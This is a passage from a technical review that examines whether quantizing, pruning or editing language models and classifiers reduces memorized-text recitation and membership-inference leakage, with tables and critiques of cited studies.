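| FP4 | 17.6% (21.22) | 13.2% (20.59) | 46.0% (8.32) |

At 8 bits, all three models recited at least 97% as much memorized text as they did at the reference precision. At 4 bits, all three recited substantially less. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average number of correct tokens before the first mistake fell from about 28 to 12 under 4-bit NF4 quantization.

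To compare the loss of memorized text with the loss of general ability, Sasi defines a selectivity ratio. Let m be the share of recitation that survives and c the share of capability that survives, measured as the original perplexity divided by the new one. Then

selectivity = log m / log c.

A selectivity above 1 means that recitation falls faster than capability. For the 1-billion-parameter model under NF4, m = 0.596 / 0.830 = 0.718 and c = 7.58 / 7.90 = 0.959. The ratio of their logarithms, −0.331 and −0.041, gives a selectivity of about 8. The two smaller models had selectivities between 2 and 3 at 4 bits. Sasi concludes that quantization removes memorized text selectively but is not a privacy defence, because the largest model lost only 4% of its capability and kept 72% of its recitation.

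The second conclusion is sound, but a selectivity ratio above 1 doesn't show that rounding harms memorized tokens more than other tokens. Perplexity averages over single tokens, while an exact match requires every token to be right, so the same damage per token breaks more matches when the suffix is longer. If errors were independent, damage that left 72% of 32-token suffixes intact would leave about half of 64-token suffixes intact, and the ratio would double to 16.

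Sasi suggests that verbatim memories depend on finely tuned weights that are partly separable from general ability. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found nearly the opposite, that memorization is intertwined with a model's general capabilities and is hard to suppress without degrading the model. We cannot use the selectivity ratio to decide between these accounts of where models store memorized text, because its size depends on the length of the test.

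The design may also overstate how much recitation falls. Rounding could cause the model to start reciting some borderline passages, but the test would miss these because it includes only passages that the original model already recites.

Sasi also argues that the surviving share grows with model size, which would make the problem worse in the much larger models that companies deploy. This claim rests on only three models, and their shares under NF4 did not rise steadily: 0.39, 0.27 and 0.72, from smallest to largest. The overall damage from quantization explains the results better than size does. NF4 raised perplexity by 41% in the smallest model, 73% in the middle one and 4% in the largest, and the more a model's perplexity rose, the less it recited. Almost all of the eight 4-bit results in the table fit this pattern. Frantar and colleagues found that larger models are generally easier to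 quantize without damage, which is a reason to expect more memorized text to survive in them, though it is not a measurement of how much does.

### Records learned in fine-tuning

Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned five open models on 3,000 emails from Enron, a US energy company whose messages became public during a regulatory investigation. They mixed in 100 canaries, each an invented business email with a random 10-character reference number, a 12-digit account number and a date. They split the canaries into four equal groups and included each canary 3, 10, 30 or 100 times, depending on its group. These copies made up 3,575 of the 6,575 training records, so the test is far more severe than ordinary fine-tuning.

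The tester prompts the model with a canary's opening, up to the words "Confidential reference number:", and counts a success if greedy decoding correctly reproduces at least the next 10 characters. The table shows the results for fine-tuning with all weights trainable.

| Model | Training runs | 16-bit | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 | 30.3% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 26.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
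| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 30.3% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 30.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |

AWQ leaked less than Q4_K_M in every model. On Llama 3.2 1B, where the team had the most data, the gap appeared in all five runs and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.000002). The team tested GPTQ only on this model, and the GPTQ version reproduced no canaries in three runs, compared with 5.3% for Q4_K_M on the same runs. An 8-bit version reproduced the same canaries as the 16-bit model.

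The greedy test could have missed secrets that survived, so on one run the team also drew up to 100 random completions for each canary. The 16-bit model produced 30 of the 100 secrets, and the AWQ model produced at most one. Looser matching did not recover them either. As measured by an embedding model, 33 outputs closely resembled the true text in meaning under Q4_K_M, compared with 1 under AWQ.

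AWQ's default setting uses about 4.25 bits per weight and Q4_K_M about 4.7, so the difference in extraction might only reflect AWQ's use of fewer bits. The team tested this on one run by giving AWQ more scaling factors. The AWQ model still reproduced no canaries at about 4.5 bits and reproduced 4 at about 5 bits, compared with 6 for Q4_K_M and 25 for a format with about 5.5 bits. The number of bits clearly matters, and the quantization method seems to matter too, though the evidence at matched sizes is only a handful of canaries.

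The main experiments calibrated AWQ and GPTQ on the fine-tuning emails, which used the private data a second time. This turned out to be unnecessary, as models quantized with AWQ reproduced no canaries whether the calibration data was Wikipedia text, Enron emails, canaries alone or a mixture. The insurance firm could calibrate on public text, and the data processing inequality would then apply to the 4-bit model.

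### Rounding error against the top token's lead

A model recites a secret only if the correct token stays ahead of every alternative at each step. The margin m is the gap between the highest logit, or raw token score, and the runner-up's. Quantization adds an error d to every logit, and the output changes when

d(runner-up) − d(top token) > m.

Suppose the next digit of a reference number is 4, with a logit of 12.0, and the runner-up is 7, with a logit of 11.1. If rounding lowers the first logit by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.5, the changes exceed the 0.9 margin and the model prints 7, so its copy of the number is wrong from that digit on.

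It takes a much larger error to change the top token when the model is confident. If only two tokens are plausible, a top probability of 71% corresponds to a logit margin of 0.9, and 99.99% to a margin of 9.2. Kapelinski and Kreutz found roughly those average probabilities at two kinds of position in Llama 3.2 1B, and measured how often quantization changed the top token at each.

| Position | Top probability before rounding | Tokens that change under Q4_K_M | Tokens that change under AWQ |
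|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a canary's secret | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Fixed wording shared by the canaries | 99.99% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Emails outside the training data | 55% | 17% | 30% |

This explains how a 4-bit model can write a canary's standard wording perfectly and still get the reference number wrong. Margins alone cannot explain the last row, because the model was less confident on ordinary emails than on secrets, yet fewer tokens changed in the emails. The rounding error was also more than twice as large at the secrets, and it pointed more directly at the token the model was about to output.

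They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Rounding does not just erase the fine-tuning. GPTQ preserved the changes to individual weights almost intact and still recited nothing.
- The layers did not process canaries less accurately than other text. Their error on canaries was between 0.50 and 0.99 times the error on ordinary text.
- The canaries did not produce unusually extreme values inside the network, where their activations were only 1.16 times as peaked as those of other text.
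- The two software packages did not cause the difference, since the 16-bit model in one and the 8-bit model in the other recited identical canaries.

The direction of the error matters less than this account implies. Random noise of the same size changed 73% to 88% as many tokens as the quantization error did, so size alone could account for most of the changes. The measurements at the start of the secrets also appear to cover all the canaries, including the roughly 70% that even the 16-bit model did not recite, so they don't isolate the tokens that a model had memorized well enough to recite. A calculation that treats token errors as independent overestimates extraction under Q4_K_M, so Kapelinski and Kreutz use the rates only to explain the direction of the effect.

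It is less clear why calibration makes such a difference. Kapelinski and Kreutz propose that AWQ and GPTQ shift rounding error away from the parts of the network that the calibration text uses and onto the parts that predict rare tokens. If so, calibrating on the canaries should have protected them, but the model still recited none. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) found that the strength of AWQ's scaling depends mostly on the model and little on the calibration text, which may explain this result.

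Some of AWQ's advantage on Llama 3.2 1B may also come from damaging the model more overall. AWQ raised perplexity on held-out emails by 12.3%, while Q4_K_M raised it by only 4.7%, and Sasi's results show that recitation falls as perplexity rises. At 7 billion parameters, AWQ raised perplexity by just 0.2% and still leaked far less than Q4_K_M, which counts against this explanation, but the team did not measure Q4_K_M's perplexity at that size.

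AWQ's advantage may also disappear in newer 4-bit formats. *Scale-QLoRA* tested AWQ on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, whose format uses a shared scale for each small block of weights. AWQ's median rounding error was almost the same as that of round-to-nearest (0.0511 against 0.0522). A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will recite less training data because it was quantized with AWQ.

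### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many firms fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small adapter. Kapelinski and Kreutz trained such adapters on three of the models, merged them into the weights and then quantized the result. The 16-bit models reproduced 23% to 28% of the canaries, but the models quantized with Q4_K_M or AWQ reproduced none.

LoRA changes each weight much less than full fine-tuning does. In the example block, if fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.33 to 0.34, round-to-nearest rounds both values to 0.30 and the change disappears. Rounding can also undo unlearning, where developers make small weight changes to remove text. When the team made the changes larger by raising the learning rate tenfold on the 3-billion-parameter model, recitation returned to 25% under Q4_K_M and 7% under AWQ.

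This protection depends on merging the adapter before rounding. QLoRA, which introduced NF4, quantizes the original model first and then trains a 16-bit adapter on top of it. If the firm ships that adapter as it is, nothing rounds the weights that learned the letters. *A Study on the Extraction of Training Dataset from Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Vavekanand, Ruzimbaevich and Jumaniyozova, 2025) used QLoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 invented customers with credit card numbers. Models with a 4-bit base memorized less than those with an 8-bit or 16-bit base. Even so, the paper describes extraction as relatively straightforward for an attacker with direct access to the model, especially when the training loss covered the prompts that contained the card numbers.

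### Accuracy, model size and real personal data

AWQ's effect on model quality varied across tests and model sizes. On Llama 3.2 1B, it made no clear difference to scores on a science quiz or a test of pronoun resolution, but it lowered the score by 2.2 percentage points on HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose a plausible ending for an everyday situation. Perplexity on held-out emails rose by 12.3% at 1 billion parameters, 2.2% at 3 billion and 0.2% at 7 billion. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose more at 7 billion, by 4.4%.

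The results for the two largest models are less certain because each comes from one training run. At 7 billion parameters, the 95% confidence interval is 2.2% to 12.6% for AWQ and 16.0% to 33.6% for Q4_K_M. These intervals account for the limited number of canaries but not for variation between training runs. In the 3-billion-parameter model, AWQ changed 90% of the tokens in the canaries' fixed wording, even though the model had assigned them probabilities near 1. The margin explanation does not predict this, and Kapelinski and Kreutz report it as an unexplained anomaly.

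Canaries that appear up to 100 times are also much easier to memorize than most real records. The team therefore looked for real email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and dollar amounts that appeared at most three times in the training emails. They compared 100 of these with 100 similar details from emails outside that training set. The second group shows how often a model succeeds by guessing or from earlier training.

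| Model and format | Details from training emails | Details from other emails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 16-bit | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Q4_K_M | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 16-bit | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | 4% | 3% |

The 16-bit 7-billion-parameter model completed five more details from its training emails than from other emails, and both 4-bit methods reduced that gap to one. The direction matches the canary results, but a difference of 10 versus 5 in samples of 100 could easily be chance. The test gives no reason to prefer AWQ to Q4_K_M for records that appear once or twice. For the insurance firm, the choice of quantizer probably matters most for details that recur in many letters, such as the policy number of a customer who writes every month.

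### When membership inference and extraction disagree

Kapelinski and Kreutz also show how much the results of membership inference and extraction can differ on the same quantized model. They attacked Llama 3.2 1B with Min-K%, which averages the log-probability of the least likely 20% of tokens in a text. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text, because memorized text should contain few tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

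When the outside records were artificial texts unlike the emails, the attack's AUC fell only slightly after AWQ, from 1.00 on the 16-bit model to 0.97, while extraction fell from 30% to zero.

The result reversed when the outside records were Enron emails that the model had not trained on. The AUC fell from 0.83 on the 16-bit model to 0.22 after AWQ, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. AWQ lowered the canaries' average log-probability from −0.03 to −6.12, which was still higher than the artificial texts' average of about −9.15 but lower than the unseen emails' average of −3.49. The attack therefore rated the unseen emails as more likely to be training records than the canaries. An attacker who noticed this could reverse the rule and reach an AUC of 0.78.

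Neither comparison isolates the effect of membership in the training data. Random digits make a canary harder to predict than an ordinary email, whether or not the model trained on the canary. A fair comparison would use canaries from the same template that were left out of training, but the study did not include any. With those, an auditor could test, as the exposure measure does, whether the quantized model still gives planted numbers a higher probability than other numbers.

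The team also ran a simplified version of LiRA with one shadow model instead of many. With unseen emails as the outside records, it identified no canaries at a 1% false-positive rate in either the AWQ model or the 16-bit one. The 16-bit model prints more than a quarter of the canaries when prompted, so the attack must have been too weak to detect obvious memorization. Its failure on the AWQ model is therefore no evidence that the canaries are undetectable.

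### Why the two studies differ

The two studies found very different effects from 4-bit rounding without calibration. At 1 billion parameters, 72% of the recitation in Sasi's study survived NF4, but only 15% of the canary recitation survived Q4_K_M (it fell from 26.6% to 4.0%). Coarser storage cannot explain the larger loss under Q4_K_M, which uses slightly more bits per weight than NF4.

How the models learned the text is a more likely reason. Sasi's passages came from the original training, which formed all of the model's weights. The canaries came from a short fine-tuning run that changed existing weights slightly, and the LoRA results show that rounding can erase small changes completely. The type of text may also matter, because grammar and context help a damaged model continue a natural passage but not a random reference number. The models also differ in design and training, and nobody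 has run both tests on one model with the same quantizers.

So far, the AWQ results apply only to recently fine-tuned records. Neither study tested whether AWQ would stop a model from reproducing a book it memorized in its original training.

Neither study supports a simple rule about model size. Kapelinski and Kreutz describe leakage under Q4_K_M as growing from 4% to 16% to 24% at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. That sequence omits the smallest model, which leaked 23%, and combines models from different families. The share of recitation that survived Q4_K_M was 76%, 15%, 45%, 53% and 80%, from the smallest model to the largest.

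Direct tests also appear to cover only quantized models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes one method for detecting subtler leaks, but no published work seems to have applied such methods to a large model before and after quantization.

Some of the largest open models are no longer trained in 16 bits and then rounded. The gpt-oss models ship with their largest weight matrices in 4 bits, and Kimi K2 Thinking is designed to run in 4 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's small models stored far more facts when trained in 4 bits than when rounded after training, so a natively 4-bit model could retain much more memorized text than these experiments suggest.

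## Pruning and other ways of cutting weights

Developers often prune a network and then retrain it on its original data. Many studies report the two steps as one procedure, but they can affect privacy in opposite ways. Removing weights reduces how much memorized training data a language model reproduces. Retraining on the original records has often left classifiers, which label inputs instead of generating text, more exposed to membership inference than they were before pruning.

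### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, comes in two forms. Layer-wise pruning removes the same share from every layer. Global pruning ranks all the weights together, so a layer with many small weights loses more of them.

In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) tested both forms on five Pythia models. They removed 10% to 15% of the weights in the smallest model and 35% to 45% in the largest, and they describe no retraining afterwards. They then prompted each model with the openings of 5,000 training sequences. The table shows the share of these sequences that the smallest and largest models completed, averaged over two pruning levels and four prompt lengths.

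| Where the team removed weights | 160M: recited | 160M: perplexity | 12B: recited | 12B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unpruned) | 0.65% | 24.41 | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| All layers, layer-wise | 0.16% | 28.45 | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| All layers, global | 0.12% | 29.16 | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Attention layers only | 0.08% | 34.84 | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 0.12% | 30.21 | 1.2% | 8.79 |
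| Last quarter of the layers | 0.10% | 28.99 | 1.0% | 8.33 |

As with rounding, recitation fell further in the model that pruning damaged more. Global pruning raised the small model's perplexity by 19% and left 18% of its recitation, while in the large model it raised perplexity by 11% and left 64%. Pruning only the attention layers cut recitation most but also did the most damage. In the large model, pruning the last quarter of the layers gave the best tradeoff, removing more recitation than global pruning at nearly the same perplexity.

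The exact figures are unreliable. A rate of 0.12% is only six sequences in a sample of 5,000. The same unpruned 410-million-parameter model reproduces about 1.5% of the sequences in the results for lighter pruning but 0.5% in those for heavier pruning. The rates also barely change as the prompt grows from 50 to 500 tokens, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts extract far more. Gupta and colleagues recommend pruning as a baseline defence against membership inference, but they did not run a membership inference attack.

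*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) provides the closest evidence on deleting whole layers. It tested Pythia and GPT-Neo models with the attention part of selected blocks bypassed. Bypassing attention in later blocks suppressed memorized text with little rise in perplexity, but doing so in early blocks made the model's output collapse.

### Removing attention heads

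A pruned model can stop reciting training data because it no longer works. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested for this by comparing the effects of pruning attention heads chosen for their redundancy with those of pruning heads chosen at random.

To find redundant heads, they froze the model's weights and gave each head a switch with an adjustable setting α. A head stays on while σ(α), a function that maps α to a value between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. They then adjusted the settings to minimize

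max(0, loss with some heads off − original loss) + λ · Σ σ(α), summed over all heads.

The first term penalizes any loss of quality on a benchmark, and the second penalizes each head that stays on. The results below use the Wikipedia text in WikiText-103 as the benchmark. The team measured perplexity on a separate part of that text and counted the known memorized sequences for which each model, given 32 tokens, still produced the next 32.

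| Model | Version | Heads kept | Perplexity | Sequences recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Unpruned | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| GPT-2-XL | Redundant heads removed | 471 | 9.16 | 473 |
| GPT-2-XL | Random heads removed | 471 | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unpruned | 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Redundant heads removed | 628 | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Random heads removed | 628 | 18.30 | 4,326 |
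| Pythia 6.9B | Unpruned | 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Redundant heads removed | 650 | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Random heads removed | 650 | 17.20 | 4,751 |

Removing redundant heads from GPT-2-XL cut its recitation by 91.5% and improved its perplexity. Removing heads at random cut recitation even more, but left the model barely able to predict text.

Which heads were removed affected recitation much less than quality. With 50-token prompts, Pythia 2.8B recited 4,770 sequences after losing its redundant heads and 4,661 after losing random ones. Choosing heads with a different benchmark, LAMBADA, led to fewer removals and a smaller fall in recitation, so the fall seems to depend mostly on how many heads are removed. The random-removal results for GPT-2-XL need checking, because the paper gives identical counts for removing 729 heads and 558 heads.

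The improved perplexity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team selected heads to suit WikiText and then measured quality only on WikiText. This selection may have tuned the model to encyclopedia articles and weakened its other abilities. The two benchmarks led to different sets of redundant heads, which makes this more likely. Anyone who prunes heads this way would need to test the model on every kind of task it will be used for.

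Before pruning, the gap between the two highest token logits in Pythia 2.8B averaged 8.8 on memorized sequences and 2.0 on other text. Pruning reduced the gap to 3.6 on memorized sequences but barely changed it on other text, where it was 1.9. This fits the explanation for 4-bit rounding, in which a secret survives only while every correct token remains the most probable. The pruned model is still more confident on the memorized sequences, though this may be partly because those sequences are more predictable. Greedy decoding could therefore miss text that repeated sampling would recover, a limit that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge.

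### Retraining on the original data

Suppose a model's average loss is 2.1 on the firm's training letters and 2.6 on new ones, a gap of 0.5. Pruning might raise these losses to 2.9 and 3.3, narrowing the gap to 0.4. If the firm then retrains the model on the letters, the losses might fall to 1.9 and 2.7. The model works again, but the gap is now 0.8, so a loss attack separates the two groups more easily. These numbers are invented, but several studies of classifiers have found this pattern.

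Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, tested an attack after pruning and again after retraining, using models trained on clothing photographs, shopping records and location check-ins. The attack guessed that a record was in the training data if the model was very confident about the record's label. Pruning alone lowered the accuracy of both the attack and the model. Retraining then raised the attack's accuracy above its level on the unpruned model. With very heavy pruning, the attack's accuracy fell again because retraining could no longer restore the model's accuracy.

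Duddu and colleagues suggest that retraining forces the same information into fewer weights, so each weight holds more. That alone can't explain a rise in leakage, since an attacker benefits from the total information about a record, not the amount per weight. A more direct explanation is that retraining gives the model another chance to fit the private records, so the data processing inequality no longer limits the leakage.

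*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022) reports a much larger test, with 255 pruned models. Yuan and Zhang removed 50% to 90% of the prunable weights from image and tabular classifiers, then fine-tuned them on the original data. At similar test accuracy, most pruning methods left the model easier to attack than the original.

Yuan and Zhang's main comparison overstates the increase, because they attacked the pruned models with a new method and the originals with a simpler one. The confidence gap is better evidence, because they measured it for both. It is the average probability a model gives the correct label on training records, minus the same average on records outside the training set. Pruning followed by fine-tuning widened this gap in most settings. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between pruning methods may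 be noise.

Developers often prune in several rounds and retrain after each, because this preserves accuracy better than one large cut. To remove 60% of the weights in five rounds, they remove 1 − 0.4^(1/5), or about 17%, of the remaining weights each time. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that eight attacks were more accurate on models pruned this way than on models pruned once. At a 1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 14.0% of the training records on CIFAR-10, 51.4% on CIFAR-100 (a harder image dataset) and 48.3% on the location check-ins. The paper gives no matching figures for unpruned models, so these rates don't show how much of the exposure pruning caused.

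They also tested the role of data reuse. In one experiment, they retrained the pruned location model on only part of its data in each pass. The accuracy of a simple confidence attack fell from 86.6% to 72.5% (guessing scores about 50%), while the model's own accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 62.9%. This is good evidence that repeated exposure to the records causes much of the leak. It also suggests that an unpruned model might leak just as much after the same number of extra passes. Testing one would show whether pruning itself adds to the leak.

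On CINIC, another image dataset, LiRA identified 15.2% of the records most prone to memorization but 2.8% of the others. The memorization-prone records tend to be unusual ones that a model labels correctly only if it has trained on them.

### How far the classifier results apply to language models

The classifiers in these studies were trained on the same records dozens of times, both before and after pruning. A large language model is trained on most of its original text far fewer times, and its developer may not retrain it after pruning. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) describes Wanda, which removes half of a model's weights without changing the others. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 7.26, against 7.22 for a method that also adjusts the remaining weights. The classifier results give little reason to expect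 more leakage from a language model pruned this way, without retraining.

Membership attacks on pruned language models support that view. *SoK* (2024), a study of defences for fine-tuned language models, reports that attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5 generally weakened as the share of weights removed rose from 10% to 90%. But whenever the attack's AUC on a RoBERTa model fell below 0.6, the model had lost more than 20% of its task accuracy.

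A more selective method did better on a Gemma 2 2B model fine-tuned on records containing personal details. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) removed at most 3.2% of the model's neurons, choosing those that seemed to encode personal details. Before pruning, an attack that compared the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's identified 44.7% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate. It identified 5.7% to 11.0% after targeted pruning, compared with 17.5% to 31.6% after removing the same number of random neurons. The attack's AUC was still between 0.73 and 0.83 after targeted pruning, so the model continued to reveal a good deal about which records were in its training data. A third method brought a simpler attack close to guessing, but multiplied the model's perplexity on new text by at least 258.

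The case that matters most for the insurance firm is fine-tuning a model on 10,000 letters for several passes, pruning it and retraining it on the same letters. This closely resembles the classifier experiments, but no published study appears to have measured leakage before and after these steps in a language model. Until one does, the firm should assume that retraining can restore or increase the leakage that pruning removed. It could avoid most of that risk by retraining on public text.

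### Removing weight directions tied to recitation

Pruning treats each weight separately, but a network's behaviour depends on combinations of weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations, or directions, that a model uses mainly to recite memorized text.

The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage has high curvature in some directions, because small changes there spoil its exact wording. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so each has low curvature when averaged over many texts. Directions that support grammar or other shared skills matter for many texts, so their average curvature stays high. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore damage recitation more than general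 ability.

To estimate the curvature, the team ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix W they recorded the inputs to the layer and the gradients at its output, which measure how changes there affect the loss. They found the main directions of variation in each, v for the inputs and u for the gradients, and rewrote the matrix as

W = Σ C_ij · u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j.

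If λ_i and μ_j are the strengths of directions u_i and v_j, the estimated curvature of each component is λ_i · μ_j. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, the team kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

Two other methods served as comparisons. The first, low-rank truncation, splits a matrix into components by singular value decomposition and drops the weakest. Developers also use it for compression, because a matrix with fewer components takes less space. The second, Balanced Subnet, takes a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to remove. The tests prompted the model with 64 tokens of a web passage and checked the 48-token continuation. They also checked the last eight tokens of historical quotations.

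| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Web passages recited | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Low-rank truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Balanced Subnet worked well on web passages like those on its list but left most of the quotations intact. The other two methods didn't need a list to make their cuts, although the team used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The curvature edit doesn't make the model smaller, because the edited matrices keep their full size and rank.

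The edit harmed some abilities much more than others. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city. If an insurance firm used this edit to suppress policy numbers, the model might also miscalculate payouts or fail to recall rarely used policy terms.

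Some memorized text could still be extracted. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect some of it to return with further training.

### Whether memorized text has its own weights

The strongest evidence that memorized answers and general skills are stored separately comes from an image classifier that the same team trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The model could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the curvature edit, the share of those images that it gave the memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share that it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

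The separation is much less clean in language models. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, so they also respond to ordinary text. The losses in arithmetic and factual recall also suggest this overlap, and they fit Huang and colleagues' finding that verbatim memorization is intertwined with a model's general abilities.

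A fall in recitation is also weak evidence of where a model stores the text. Researchers have sharply reduced recitation by removing attention heads, small weights throughout the network, or components of a few middle or late layers. Low-rank truncation of a single layer worked about as well as the curvature edit of three different layers. If each passage were stored in one place, these cuts should not all have worked. Damage almost anywhere in the network can break an exact match of 32 or 48 tokens while leaving much of the information in place.

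## Membership inference on quantized models and on several versions at once

A compressed model that no longer reproduces a record may still reveal that the record was in its training data. On most models tested, membership attacks work almost as well after rounding to 8 bits, and not much worse after rounding to 4. An attacker who can query both the original model and a compressed version sometimes learns far more than from either one alone. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text.

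### One quantized model

Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, ran eight membership attacks on classifiers quantized in six ways. Three of the quantization methods round a finished model, and the other three are forms of quantization-aware training. They used two image datasets and two tabular datasets, and rounded both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a network computes for each input).

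At 8 bits, the attacks worked as well as at full precision. At 4 bits, the effect varied by model. The table shows results for RMIA, an attack related to LiRA that needs less compute, before and after rounding with PyTorch's built-in 4-bit quantizer.

| Model and data | Attack accuracy: full precision | Attack accuracy: 4-bit | True-positive rate at 1% false positives: full precision | True-positive rate at 1% false positives: 4-bit |
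|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 images | 87.1% | 82.5% | 51.8% | 42.6% |
| MobileNetV2, CINIC-10 images | 77.8% | 53.4% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Five-layer network, Texas records | 71.9% | 71.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Five-layer network, location records | 74.3% | 74.4% | 17.5% | 12.0% |

The attack's accuracy alone is misleading for two of these models. For the model trained on location records, accuracy didn't change, but the attack confidently identified about a third fewer people. For MobileNetV2, accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level of random guessing, but the attack still identified more than four times as many training images as guessing would at the same false-positive rate.

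An attacker who has the weights can do even better. Two of the eight attacks also use gradients from the last layer, which an outsider can compute only with a copy of the model. On ResNet-18, the stronger of the two identified 82.4% of the training images at a 1% false-positive rate before quantization and 69.2% afterwards. These figures, rather than those in the table, are the relevant comparison for a firm that publishes a 4-bit model for download.

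The success of membership inference also depends on the quantizer. On ResNet-18, two of the three quantization-aware methods left RMIA's accuracy at 86% or more. The third, BSQ, which penalizes the model during training for every bit it uses, lowered it to 70.2%.

At 2 bits, most attacks did little better than guessing, but the models had usually stopped working. Under two of the quantization methods, ResNet-18 labelled only about 1% of its own training images correctly and MobileNetV2 about 10%, no better than random guessing on datasets with 100 and 10 classes respectively.

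Fu and colleagues examined why 4-bit rounding protected MobileNetV2 much more than ResNet-18. MobileNetV2's training accuracy fell closer to its test accuracy, and its uncertainty about training images became more like its uncertainty about other images. They conclude that these changes in output fully explain the effect. This nearly restates the result, because most of the attacks compare those same outputs. MobileNetV2, a lightweight network, also lost more accuracy at 4 bits than ResNet-18 did under most methods, so general damage to the model may explain part of the difference.

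Defences applied during training reduced attack accuracy much more than rounding did. On the full-precision ResNet-18, training with dropout, which switches off a random 15% of the neurons at each step, lowered one attack's accuracy from 85.2% to 55.6%. Differentially private training at ε = 5 lowered it to 51.2%. Rounding those models to 4 bits with the built-in quantizer lowered it by another one to three points. Every defence also made the model itself somewhat less accurate, and differential privacy had the largest effect.

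### Two more favourable studies

Two other studies describe quantization as good for privacy, although at 4 bits their numbers are close to those of Fu and colleagues.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, rounded the weights of image classifiers to 4, 2 and 1.58 bits. At 1.58 bits each weight takes one of three values, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. They attacked the models with LiRA and measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 4 bits this rate was about the same as at full precision, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly higher under one method (7.9% against 7.8%). Rounding to fewer bits reduced the leak. On CIFAR-100, the true-positive rate fell from 37.7% at full precision to 22.0% at 2 bits and 0.3% at 1.58 bits with AdaRound, a method that learns whether to round each weight up or down. The 1.58-bit model labelled 62.4% of new images correctly, compared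 with 70.2% for the original.

The two studies therefore agree about 4-bit models but disagree about models with fewer bits. The likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues rounded only the weights, gave each output channel its own scale and calibrated on 1,024 training images. Their 2-bit models stayed usable, and one method lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on each of the three datasets. Fu and colleagues also rounded the activations to 2 bits, which probably caused most of their models' loss of accuracy. Rounding to 2 bits is no use as a defense if it prevents leakage by breaking the model, and a 2-bit model that still works can leak a good deal.

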